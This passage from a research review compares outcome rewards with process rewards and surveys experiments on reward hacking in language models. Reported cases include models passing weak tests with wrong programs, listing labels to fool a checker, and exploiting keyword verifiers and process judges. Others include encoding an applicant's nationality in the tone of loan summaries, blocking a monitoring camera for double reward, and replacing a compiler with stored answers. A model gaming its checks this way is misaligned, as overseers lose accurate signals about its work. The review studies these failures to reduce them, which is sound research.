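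Han and colleagues object that rubric rewards add an indirect step between training and the real goal. The experiments so far can't show whether that step matters, because Chai and colleagues did not train a model on outcomes, Han and colleagues did not train one on a rubric, and the two studies used different models and questions.

### Turning forecasting into a test of Goodhart's law

In most of these forecasting experiments, the training reward and the true utility are the same kind of score on different questions, so the outcome arm resembles the ceiling arm of the four-arm design. Better forecasts on new questions show that the model learned something general, but without a proxy arm for comparison, they don't show that outcome rewards resist Goodhart's law.

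A rubric could supply the rewards for the ordinary opinion arm, and betting prices could help build the matched-accuracy control. Lee and colleagues suggest using prices as rewards because they are less noisy than single outcomes. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60% and the market puts it at 65%. The price is wrong by 5 percentage points, while a single result, recorded as 0% or 100%, is wrong by at least 40. But if the market makes the same mistake about every similar event, averaging more prices won't correct it. The average of about 100 independent results would typically be as close to the true chance as the price is, and more results would tend to bring it closer.

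An arm rewarded on outcomes would therefore probably need many questions before it outperformed an arm rewarded on prices. The experimenter could add random errors to the prices or combine them with other forecasts until both rewards gave equally good guidance for the chosen number of questions. All the arms should use the same model, harness and questions, with access only to news from before the forecast date and no access to betting sites. Without the date limit, agents could look up the results of past events.

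The training also needs to continue for much longer. *Future-as-Label* made one pass through its data, or 160 updates, and its scores were still improving. Chai and colleagues' rubric training used 680 questions in batches of five, or 136 updates. Finding where true utility starts to fall would require training on more new questions and, separately, testing repeated passes through the same ones. If the rubric arm's Brier score on new questions got worse while the outcome arm's did not, that would be evidence that rewarding outcomes is less prone to overoptimisation. It would not show what happens when the model can influence the result, because forecasting removes that possibility.

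## Test suites as outcome rewards

A test suite rewards an outcome that the policy controls, because the code the policy writes determines what happens when it runs, whereas a forecaster can't change the weather. An experimenter can also vary how much of that outcome the reward covers while holding everything else fixed.

### Why a passed test is an outcome and still a proxy

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. A reward based on tests is an outcome reward because it depends on what the program did, not on how convincing it looks. It is still a proxy, because users will run the program on other inputs. Suppose a task asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, and the tests use 4, 7 and 10. A program that calls every odd number prime passes all three tests and then fails on 9. The test results were accurate, but the tests covered too few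 inputs.

An experimenter could give a second arm extra tests on 2, 9 and 15. The two arms would then differ in coverage but have the same evaluator, timing and access to the measurement. This is a much cleaner comparison than replacing a rating with a load test. It can show whether a gap in an outcome reward's coverage grows as optimisation continues, but not whether rewarding outcomes works better than rewarding opinions, because both arms reward outcomes.

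The choice of checker can make a large difference. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) compared two checkers on 20 small programs, 16 of them wrong. One checker ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that just printed the expected text. It passed all 16 wrong programs, while the other checker, which had hidden tests, passed none of them. Both passed the four correct programs.

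### Zhang's comparison of weak and strong tests

Zhang trained models on Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a public set of short programming tasks. In the weak arm, models earned reward for passing a task's original tests, about 3 per task. In the strong arm, they earned it for passing the extra tests from MBPP+, an extension with about 105 per task, instead of the original ones. Zhang trained both arms on the same 250 tasks with GRPO for 400 steps, using five random seeds per arm. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion parameters). Zhang then repeated the design with DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Llama-3.2 (1 billion).

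True utility was the pass rate on the extra tests for 292 tasks that neither arm had trained on. This measure slightly favours the strong arm, because that arm's reward comes from the same kind of test and probably shares some of the same flaws.

Zhang registered the main analyses before collecting the data for them. These confirmatory results were:

- The strong arm finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The upper bound used for the decision was 0.75 points, inside the registered margin of 1.5.
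- The weak arm's false positives did not become more common. In the first quarter of training, 14.5% of its rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter.
- A cheap check before training predicted where the false positives would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The rank correlation with false positives during training was 0.80.
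- New runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models found no growth either. The Llama result is weaker, because the test would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time.

The first result rules out a loss of more than 0.75 points for the main model, but it doesn't show that the weak tests were harmless. Both arms improved by only about 2 points on average over the untrained model, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain from training.

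Zhang chose the other analyses after seeing data or did not register them as tests, so their results are exploratory. During training, the weak arm collected 8.37 points more reward than the strong arm but had no matching advantage on new tasks. Zhang also audited all 2,821 of the main model's rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests. About half (47.57%, 95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%) were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an invalid input. The estimate started at 69% and fell as Zhang revised the rules for excusing a program. For the other two models, the shares of wrong programs were 45% and 63%.

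The exploratory results also suggest that the wrong programs came largely from errors the models already made before training. Zhang examined 11 recurring errors, and nine were at least as common among the untrained models' programs that passed the weak tests as they were after training. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. Results on held-out tasks with leaky tests were inconsistent, with the strong arm leading by 1.60 points with the Qwen model and trailing by 1.39 with the DeepSeek one.

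The weak tests overstated true utility from the first steps onward, but optimisation did not increase the overstatement. True utility never fell in either arm, so the experiment can't show which suite would hold up better under optimisation pressure strong enough to make it fall.

### A shortcut that works on every task

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Their tasks describe a set of trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Their "extensional" check tests only whether the model's answer gives every listed train the right label. A model can pass it by writing "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound" and so on, without finding any rule.

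The second check renames the trains and cars before applying the model's answer. A rule about red cars still works when train 0 is renamed train 7, but a list of names does not. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check but fails the second.

They first tested finished models on 1,000 tasks. The table gives percentages for the 250 hardest.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Used a shortcut |
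| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44 | 24 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 74 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 3 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatic checks, since models trained without it used none. The evidence is mixed. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models that received such training used no shortcuts either. OLMo-3.1, which had the same training for longer, used 13 shortcuts across the 1,000 tasks. This is consistent with the idea that models find the flaw when they are optimised for longer, though 13 is a small number.

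Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the extensional check and the other by the renaming check, and scored both copies with both checks. For the copy rewarded by the extensional check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the extensional score kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the copy rewarded by the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

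There was only one run of each kind, but the size and timing of the split make chance an unlikely explanation. An experimenter who stopped at step 200 would have seen nothing wrong. The renaming check removed the shortcut that Helff and colleagues designed it to catch, but it can miss others. For example, a model could list each eastbound train by its particular combination of colours and lengths, and that list would still pass after the renaming without being a general rule.

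### Wrong answers that many prompts share

Listing the trains works on every task, whereas each wrong program in Zhang's experiment passed the tests for one particular task. In *Wrong the Same Way* (November 2026), Li, Pandey and Chen tested whether this difference matters. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, with the 100 two-digit strings as possible answers. The setup is small enough to calculate the probability of every answer exactly.

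For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. At one extreme, the wrong answer was different for every problem. At the other, it was the same for all 64 problems, such as "11". The verifier made the same number of errors in both conditions. Before training, about 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% with different wrong answers and 16.0% with a shared one. True accuracy rose from 44% to 97% in the first condition and to 84% in the second.

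The explanation lies in how training on one problem affects the others. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward, which for a pass-or-fail check is the pass rate V. An accepted answer gets a push of 1 − V and a rejected one a push of −V. If a fraction u of the problems accept "11" and the network produces it equally often on all of them, the average push on "11" is

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

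When the pass rate is 60%, a wrong answer that passes the tests on 90% of problems gets a push of +0.3, and one that passes on 10% gets a push of −0.5. As the pass rate rises during training, a push that was positive can become negative. This simple calculation ignores differences between problems, so it indicates the direction of the push but doesn't forecast results.

To check the explanation, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that training on one problem could not affect another. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer then made almost no difference.

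The rise to 16.0% is not reliable by itself, because the ten runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56% and half finished below the starting share. But with a learning rate three times higher, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. A version using GRPO gave a similar increase. At the higher learning rate, wrong answers that only one problem accepted still became rarer.

These results suggest that a developer repairing a test suite should consider the kind of errors it makes as well as their number. Li and colleagues started from a verifier with both kinds of error and removed either the shared wrong answer or the scattered ones, which were equally numerous. Removing the shared one led to 8 points more true accuracy at the lower learning rate and 38 points more at the higher one.

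Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies disagree, and they say that nobody has tested it on real language models. Their account predicts that Zhang's scattered false positives should have become rarer, but they mostly stayed level. This may be because "11" is a plausible answer to any multiplication problem, while a model asked to reverse a word almost never writes a wrong program for sorting a list. Training on other tasks can't make a program less likely if the model never writes it for them.

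### Random errors and systematic errors

All the errors described so far were systematic, because the same wrong output passes every time. Much of the evidence that imperfect verifiers are safe comes from random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and, with probability p, reversed all the test results for a group of answers to the same prompt. They drew new errors each time the prompt came up.

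With no errors, the model scored 0.890 on average in two late evaluations. Its score stayed within 1 point of that at error rates up to 20%, and was about 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower from 40% onwards. The intervals are wide, and at 20% they include a loss of up to 2.9 points.

Reversing a group's results also reverses the direction of its update. If this happens with probability p, the average update is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At a 20% error rate, the average update is 60% as strong as the correct one but has the same direction, so the main effect is slower learning. Errors in single answers did more damage than errors in whole groups. At a 10% rate, they left final scores about 2 to 3 points below those of the run without errors.

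Plesner and colleagues also ran a small comparison between running the tests and asking a language model to read the code and predict which tests it would pass. The policy's best score was 0.900 when the tests were run, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model as the judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The tests, tasks and policy were the same, so almost the only change was from measuring outcomes to predicting them. But each judge had only one run, and the judges were less accurate than the tests, so the result needs a matched-accuracy control before it can count as evidence for grounding.

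Random errors can do more harm than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a Qwen model learned almost normally when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, but a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic checker errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, changing only the checker. The table gives the percentage of new sums each model got right after training.

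| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two keywords appear in different kinds of answers, though they look equally silly as things to reward. Answers that open with "Certainly" usually go on to do the sum, while answers that mention Python tend to contain code that nobody runs, followed by an invented result. Rewarding mentions of Python therefore teaches the model to stop doing arithmetic. Rewarding "Certainly" stalls learning, because every answer soon passes and earns the same reward.

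Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. They take the starting policy's answers that contain the phrase and calculate how much better or worse than average they are by the true reward. They then used different three-word phrases as the flaw:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
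| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Rewarding phrases that accompany good answers led to a plateau. The last two phrases accompany poor answers, but only the common one caused a collapse. The model stopped using the other, "let me verify", before it had learned that the phrase earned reward. The effect was even clearer in an instruction-tuned model, which never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding that word did it no harm.

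Another of their tests is relevant to the matched-accuracy control. They halved the range of the checker that accepted near misses, so that it accepted only those that were slightly too high, or only those that were slightly too low. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes, but training against it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. A one-sided error gives the model a direction to drift in, so a more accurate reward can be a worse training target.

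### Why training records cannot reveal accepted errors

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) proves that training records alone are not enough for a developer to detect such problems. The proof assumes that the records include every prompt, output and verdict, as well as every internal detail of the model, and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

The proof compares a world where every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both worlds, and the training algorithm uses only the verdicts, so both worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities. Any alarm that uses only those records must go off equally often in both, so it can't catch the errors in the second world without raising false alarms just as often in the first.

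By the same reasoning, no method can guarantee to identify wrong answers from the records, even if someone reveals that some exist. An adjustment to training that uses only the records also cannot guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer too. The same records could occur with the accepted errors and correct answers swapped, so an adjustment that helps in one case does harm in the other.

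Moya and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Before this training, the researchers had taught the model to copy the hint in some of its answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would find such a flaw unaided.

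They then added audits, in which a trusted source checks whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method makes the wrong answers that the audits find less likely without changing the growth in the overall acceptance rate, so correct answers replace them. Accuracy rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter. A quarter was probably enough because the wrong answers all came from one habit. The theoretical guarantee requires audits that cover every wrong answer the policy gives, and scattered errors like Zhang's would be harder to cover.

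Reading the records is still useful despite the theorem. Someone who sees that the model has rewritten the checker is using outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like, which the proof excludes by treating any accepted answer as possibly correct. The theorem does rule out inferring safety from rising reward, smooth curves or more verdicts from the same tests. Zhang's extra tests and the renaming check revealed errors because they brought in independent evidence.

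### Why the studies disagree

The studies that trained language models or small networks against systematic errors differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Model size | Steps | What earns undeserved reward | Change during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang | 1–1.5 billion | 400–800 | A different wrong program for each task | Little or none |
| Helff and colleagues | 7 billion | 500 | Listing the trains, on any task | Grows from about step 250 |
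| Li and colleagues | 0.1 million | 400 | One wrong answer, on 1 to 64 problems | Falls if unshared, can rise if shared |
| Egashira and colleagues | 1.7–7 billion | 500 | A word or a near miss, on any sum | Usually takes over, unless the habit is both rare and unhelpful |

Model size alone doesn't explain the results. Zhang's models were small, but a model of about the same size learned to exploit the word "python", and Li and colleagues' network was thousands of times smaller. Larger models also don't always game more. GPT-5 used far fewer shortcuts than GPT-5 nano, probably because it could solve more of the tasks without them.

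Training length matters when there is something for the model to learn. The gap that Helff and colleagues found appeared halfway through their run, so the reward would have looked sound in a shorter experiment. But doubling the length of Zhang's runs changed little.

How much a model games its tests depends partly on the difficulty of the task. Helff and colleagues found most shortcuts on the harder half of their tasks, where an honest attempt usually received no reward. Zhang makes no claim about tasks longer than the short ones in MBPP. SpecBench, where a coding agent replaced a working compiler with a table of stored answers, suggests that long tasks leave much more room for gaming.

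The best single explanation is that the harm depends on whether the wrong outputs share a pattern the model can learn. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, similarly conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Countdown-Code also fits this explanation, because rewriting the checker works on every puzzle. However, the evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Nobody has yet varied how widely an error is shared in a full-sized language model while holding everything else fixed.

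Outcome rewards such as test suites may resist Goodhart's law better than raters' scores because the gaps in a test suite often differ from task to task. Raters' known weaknesses, such as a liking for length or a confident tone, apply to almost every prompt, so a policy can learn them once and exploit them everywhere. If this difference explains why outcome rewards help, the advantage should disappear whenever an outcome reward has one flaw that the policy can exploit on every task, as when the policy can edit the checker or a load test always takes place against a wall.

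An experimenter could test this before any training. For each reward, they would collect outputs from the starting policy that scored well but had low true utility, and identify what earned each one its score. They would then make the same change to the instructions for 50 other pieces of furniture. If the change raises the rating on 45 of them but the load-test result on only 3, the policy trained on the rating should fail first, even if the two rewards started out equally accurate. A second version of the load test, with a flaw that can be exploited on all 50, would show whether having a widely exploitable flaw matters more than measuring a real outcome.

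## Rewarding the result compared with rewarding the reasoning

Some researchers want to reward how a system works instead of what it achieves, because a system can reach a good result by means that nobody wanted. For example, a shelf with strong joints earns the same reward in a load test as one that holds only because the instructions told a tenant to bolt it to the landlord's wall. Silver and Sutton take nearly the opposite view and object to judging actions before anyone knows the consequences.

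### The argument for judging the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for supervising process in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022). In their example, a developer could train a system that advises a business by rewarding it for the returns its decisions produced, or by having it imitate decisions that looked good in advance to a human supervisor, who would use AI tools to help check them. People already trust many plans because of the reasoning behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold.

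Their main safety argument, which resembles Byrnes's, is that a capable enough system will eventually game an outcome measure, for instance by corrupting a sensor or an institution. They add that some outcomes, such as the effects of a policy over several decades, arrive too late to train on. But they admit that training directly on a metric almost always improves that metric more, so developers will feel strong pressure to do it.

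Approval of a plan is still an opinion, and a system can learn to exploit it. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* argues that training on such approval teaches an AI to get high marks from its human auditors. Its explanations would gradually become more elaborate, then manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors couldn't check them. The author still thinks this is less dangerous than rewarding real-world results, because the AI never earns reward for what its actions cause, such as gaining money or influence, but expects the resulting system to be much less capable.

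Language models have already gamed learned judges of process:

- In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model attempted a maths problem and then appended a different problem that was already solved. The judge gave the combination full marks, and accuracy on standard maths benchmarks fell to nearly zero.
- In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), models trained against one judge ended up writing empty or extremely short answers, which earned a reward of about 0.65.
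- In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before it committed to a final result. After update 30, its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

A careful person would notice an empty answer, so these failures are stronger evidence of problems with weak judges than of problems with expert supervision. The video-editing researchers reduced the problem by phasing out the process reward between updates 20 and 30. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained on outcomes alone.

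### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a language task. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school-level maths problems. In the outcome arm, the model wrote solutions and trained on those that reached the right final answer. In the process arm, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

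The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions people judged to contain at least one wrong step. In one example, the model was asked how many face masks someone uses every two days. It correctly found that the person uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. The answer of 12 was right, but the solution counts toward trace error because that step is false.

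For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Reward model fitted to final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model fitted to final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
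| Human solutions | Reward model fitted to step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The model rewarded for results and the model rewarded for reasoning were about equally good at final answers, but the one rewarded for results made more reasoning errors. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. When the models used majority voting, both raters marked reasoning errors in 7.9% of solutions from the model rewarded for results and 4.8% from the other, or about 16 and 10 of the 200 solutions checked for each model. At least one rater marked an error in 31.7% and 18.0%, respectively.

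Training against a reward model fitted to outcome labels worked much better than training against the final answers directly. It gave a final-answer error of 13.8% and a trace error of 5.5%, although no human labels of reasoning steps were used in the training. The reward model's predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer.

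They warn that mathematics is a favourable case for rewarding results, because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can help produce a highly rated outcome. For example, an assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction could change their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. If people judged each action separately, the assistant wouldn't be rewarded for the later satisfaction. The experiment couldn't test this argument, because a maths problem has no user to influence.

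Later work also supports measuring reasoning separately. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on labelled steps chose solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers, and that the gap widened as the number of candidate solutions grew. This is evidence that the model trained on steps resists optimisation pressure better, though OpenAI did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

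In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), outcome-only training raised accuracy from about 21% to about 54% but sharply degraded the reasoning. In a related comparison, the most accurate checkpoint often produced worse reasoning than an earlier one. Adding checks on the reasoning improved it greatly without changing accuracy. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), however, reports cases in which outcome-only training made the reasoning clearer and easier to verify.

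*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for mixed results. An outcome reward strengthens an intermediate step if that step leads to the right final answer more often than the alternatives do. Suppose a valid first step leads to the right answer 20% of the time, because the model usually gets the next step wrong, while a lucky shortcut leads to it 30% of the time. Outcome training will strengthen the shortcut. A better starting model that reached the right answer from the valid step 60% of the time would learn that step from the same reward.

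Some methods use both the result and the reasoning without adding them into one score. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that optimising a process judge directly, or simply combining it with the outcome reward, made training unstable. They instead used the judge to choose training examples, keeping correct answers with well-supported reasoning and incorrect answers with poorly supported reasoning. Both accuracy and reasoning improved.

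### Approval with a short horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied hacks that take several steps, in which an early action sets up a high reward for a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), credits an action only with its own reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

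- Ordinary training: reward now + expected future rewards
- MONA: reward now + approval now

The overseer must judge whether the plan seems good without seeing its results. In all three environments, both arms received the same rewards at each step, so the experiments isolate the effect of passing later rewards back to earlier actions.

In the coding environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task, then wrote a program to pass them. A language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the task. With ordinary training, the Gemini model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output.

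In the loan environment, the model wrote a summary of an application that left out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it described the same margin as needing "careful consideration".

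The third environment was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect two rewards.

| Environment | Observed reward | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Higher with ordinary training | MONA's programs passed more held-out tests |
| Loans | Higher with ordinary training | Only the ordinary model's decisions depended on nationality |
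| Camera | Higher with ordinary training | Intended behaviour: 7.7% with ordinary training, 99.9% with MONA |

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the released data from a neural-network version of the experiment. In that data, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and the MONA agent never did.

These results show that a short horizon can prevent multi-step hacks, but they don't compare outcomes with opinions, because both arms used the same rewards. Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues comes closer to that comparison. In the loan task, they replaced a language model's approval of each summary with the result of giving the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker. The approval then depended on an outcome, and the model returned to the hack of hiding nationality in the tone, because the frozen copy responded to it.

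Farquhar and colleagues argue that showing overseers the consequences may reduce flattery within a single reply but reward longer schemes that produce good-looking consequences. This concern applies to the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues used for shopping advice. MONA has the opposite weakness because it does nothing about single-step hacks, and the agent still has a reason to mislead whoever approves its actions. The agent also can't learn an excellent plan that its overseer doesn't understand, so Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems.

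The hacks also depended on the starting model. Farquhar and colleagues told the coding model that it was a "bad programmer" to leave it room to improve. *MONA three month later* reports that models rarely tried to hack in early versions of this task, so both arms of the experiment learned safe behaviour. The researchers also found they had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality in one loan experiment, instead of penalising them. The model still hid nationality, so a penalty had not caused the hiding. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly.

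Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to become less safe as approval depends more on outcomes. Heath began testing this by using learned classifiers to give approval. The best agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely finishes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the prediction remains largely untested.

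### Calculating the true reasons for a decision

In most experiments on reasoning, a person or another model decides whether the reasoning is sound. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this in the access-control experiment described earlier, where a computer can work out the true reasons for each decision. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the computer can check them all.

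A set of features is a sufficient reason if the decision would stay the same however the other features changed. It is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. If the program blocks every unauthenticated request to a public website and allows everything else, then "unauthenticated" and "public website" together form a minimal sufficient reason for a block, and the user's role is irrelevant.

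The true reward combines two quantities. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall R is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. Apart from small penalties for length and for naming the wrong decision, the reward is

2PR / (P + R).

One explanation covered a complete minimal reason but cited eight features, only three of which were relevant. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, which gave it a true reward of 0.55.

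The researchers then made seven kinds of flawed reward. Before training, they measured each one's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true rewards differ. A tie counts as half an error. If a reward ranks three pairs correctly, reverses one and ties on two, its selection error is 2/6, or 0.33. The selection error used earlier to match the bookshelf rewards instead measured how much utility the mistakes would lose.

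The model started with a true reward of 0.731 on rules it had not trained on. The table shows the results after 150 steps, with two numbers where the researchers used two random seeds.

| Reward used for training | Selection error | Final true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact reward (control) | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only: names the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency: cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
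| Recall only: covers a true reason | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The judge's selection error comes from a separate check on the training rules.

The outcome-only reward was no better than chance at choosing the more faithful explanation, since a good and a bad explanation usually both name the right decision. It also gave no learning signal in 137 of its 150 steps. But the sufficiency reward, which does assess the reasoning, did more damage. It reached 0.940 on unseen rules while true reward fell to 0.667. Citing extra features never lowers this reward, so the model learned to cite more of them. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in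 the other. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a monitor that looked only for long answers would have missed the problem.

The experiment isn't a fair test of outcome rewards in general, because the prompt already contained the decision. The model only had to repeat it, so it could learn almost nothing from the outcome. In mathematics, by contrast, getting the right answer usually requires at least some sound reasoning.

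Arunkumar and colleagues tried to predict the damage, meaning how far the final true reward fell below the control's:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal.

β was 1.81 for rewards that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. In the first sufficiency run, using the selection error on the training rules, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. The researchers had fitted β to these same runs, so the close match is not an independent test.

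They then repeated the experiment with different software, two language models and several training settings. These findings held up:

- The sufficiency reward left true reward below the control's in all ten main comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven.
- The recall-only reward also encouraged padding, and it did more damage than the sufficiency reward under the same settings.
- Missing rules and merged features again did little harm.
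- Rewards that overrated explanations did more damage for a given selection error than those that underrated them.

The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency reward caused an average loss of 0.22 in the original runs but only 0.02 to 0.10 in the ten new comparisons, and a separate, longer run showed no damage. Both values of β fell by more than two-thirds. The result for the language-model judge comes from one run, so it is weak evidence that such judges are safe.

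The researchers also tested the trained models on five real access policies. The model trained on sufficiency still cited nearly everything but had the highest average true reward, 0.779 compared with 0.728 for the untrained model. Its lead was within the margin of error, but the result shows that even an exactly calculated measure can favour padding if it gives enough credit for recall, so someone still has to decide how heavily to penalise irrelevant reasons.

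### Deciding whether the means count

Which model did better in the loan experiment depends on how true utility is defined. The ordinarily trained model did better if true utility is the share of decisions that match the records, but the model trained with MONA did better if it includes ignoring nationality. The access-control study has the same ambiguity, since the outcome-only reward is nearly perfect if users need only the decision but useless for ranking explanations if they need the reasons.

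The bookshelf experiment could produce a similar reversal. In the invented results for the four arms, heavy optimisation gave 63% sound shelves with the load test and 53% with the improved rating. Suppose buyers also need the instructions to explain correctly which fixings carry the weight, so that they can adapt the design safely. If 35% of the load-test arm's instructions and 45% of the rating arm's both produce a sound shelf and explain the fixings correctly, the load test goes from 10 points ahead to 10 points behind.

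An experimenter who compares a load test with an expert's opinion of the reasoning also changes two things at once, because one measures a result and the other gives an opinion of a process. Separating them takes four rewards:

| | Opinion | Measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | A rater predicts how strong the shelf will be | Someone loads the shelf |
| Reasoning | An expert rates the explanation | Someone removes each fixing described as essential and checks whether the shelf fails |

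Comparing the columns within a row shows whether measurement helps, and comparing the rows within a column shows whether it matters what the reward is based on. As before, the experimenter would have to match the rewards' initial accuracy.

The experimenter should define true utility before training starts, including which means are unacceptable and how much bad reasoning lowers it. A developer who cares only about sturdy shelves may accept a wrong explanation, but one who sells the instructions as a teaching kit can't. The experimenter should also publish separate scores for results and reasoning, so that readers with different priorities can see which reward would have served them better.
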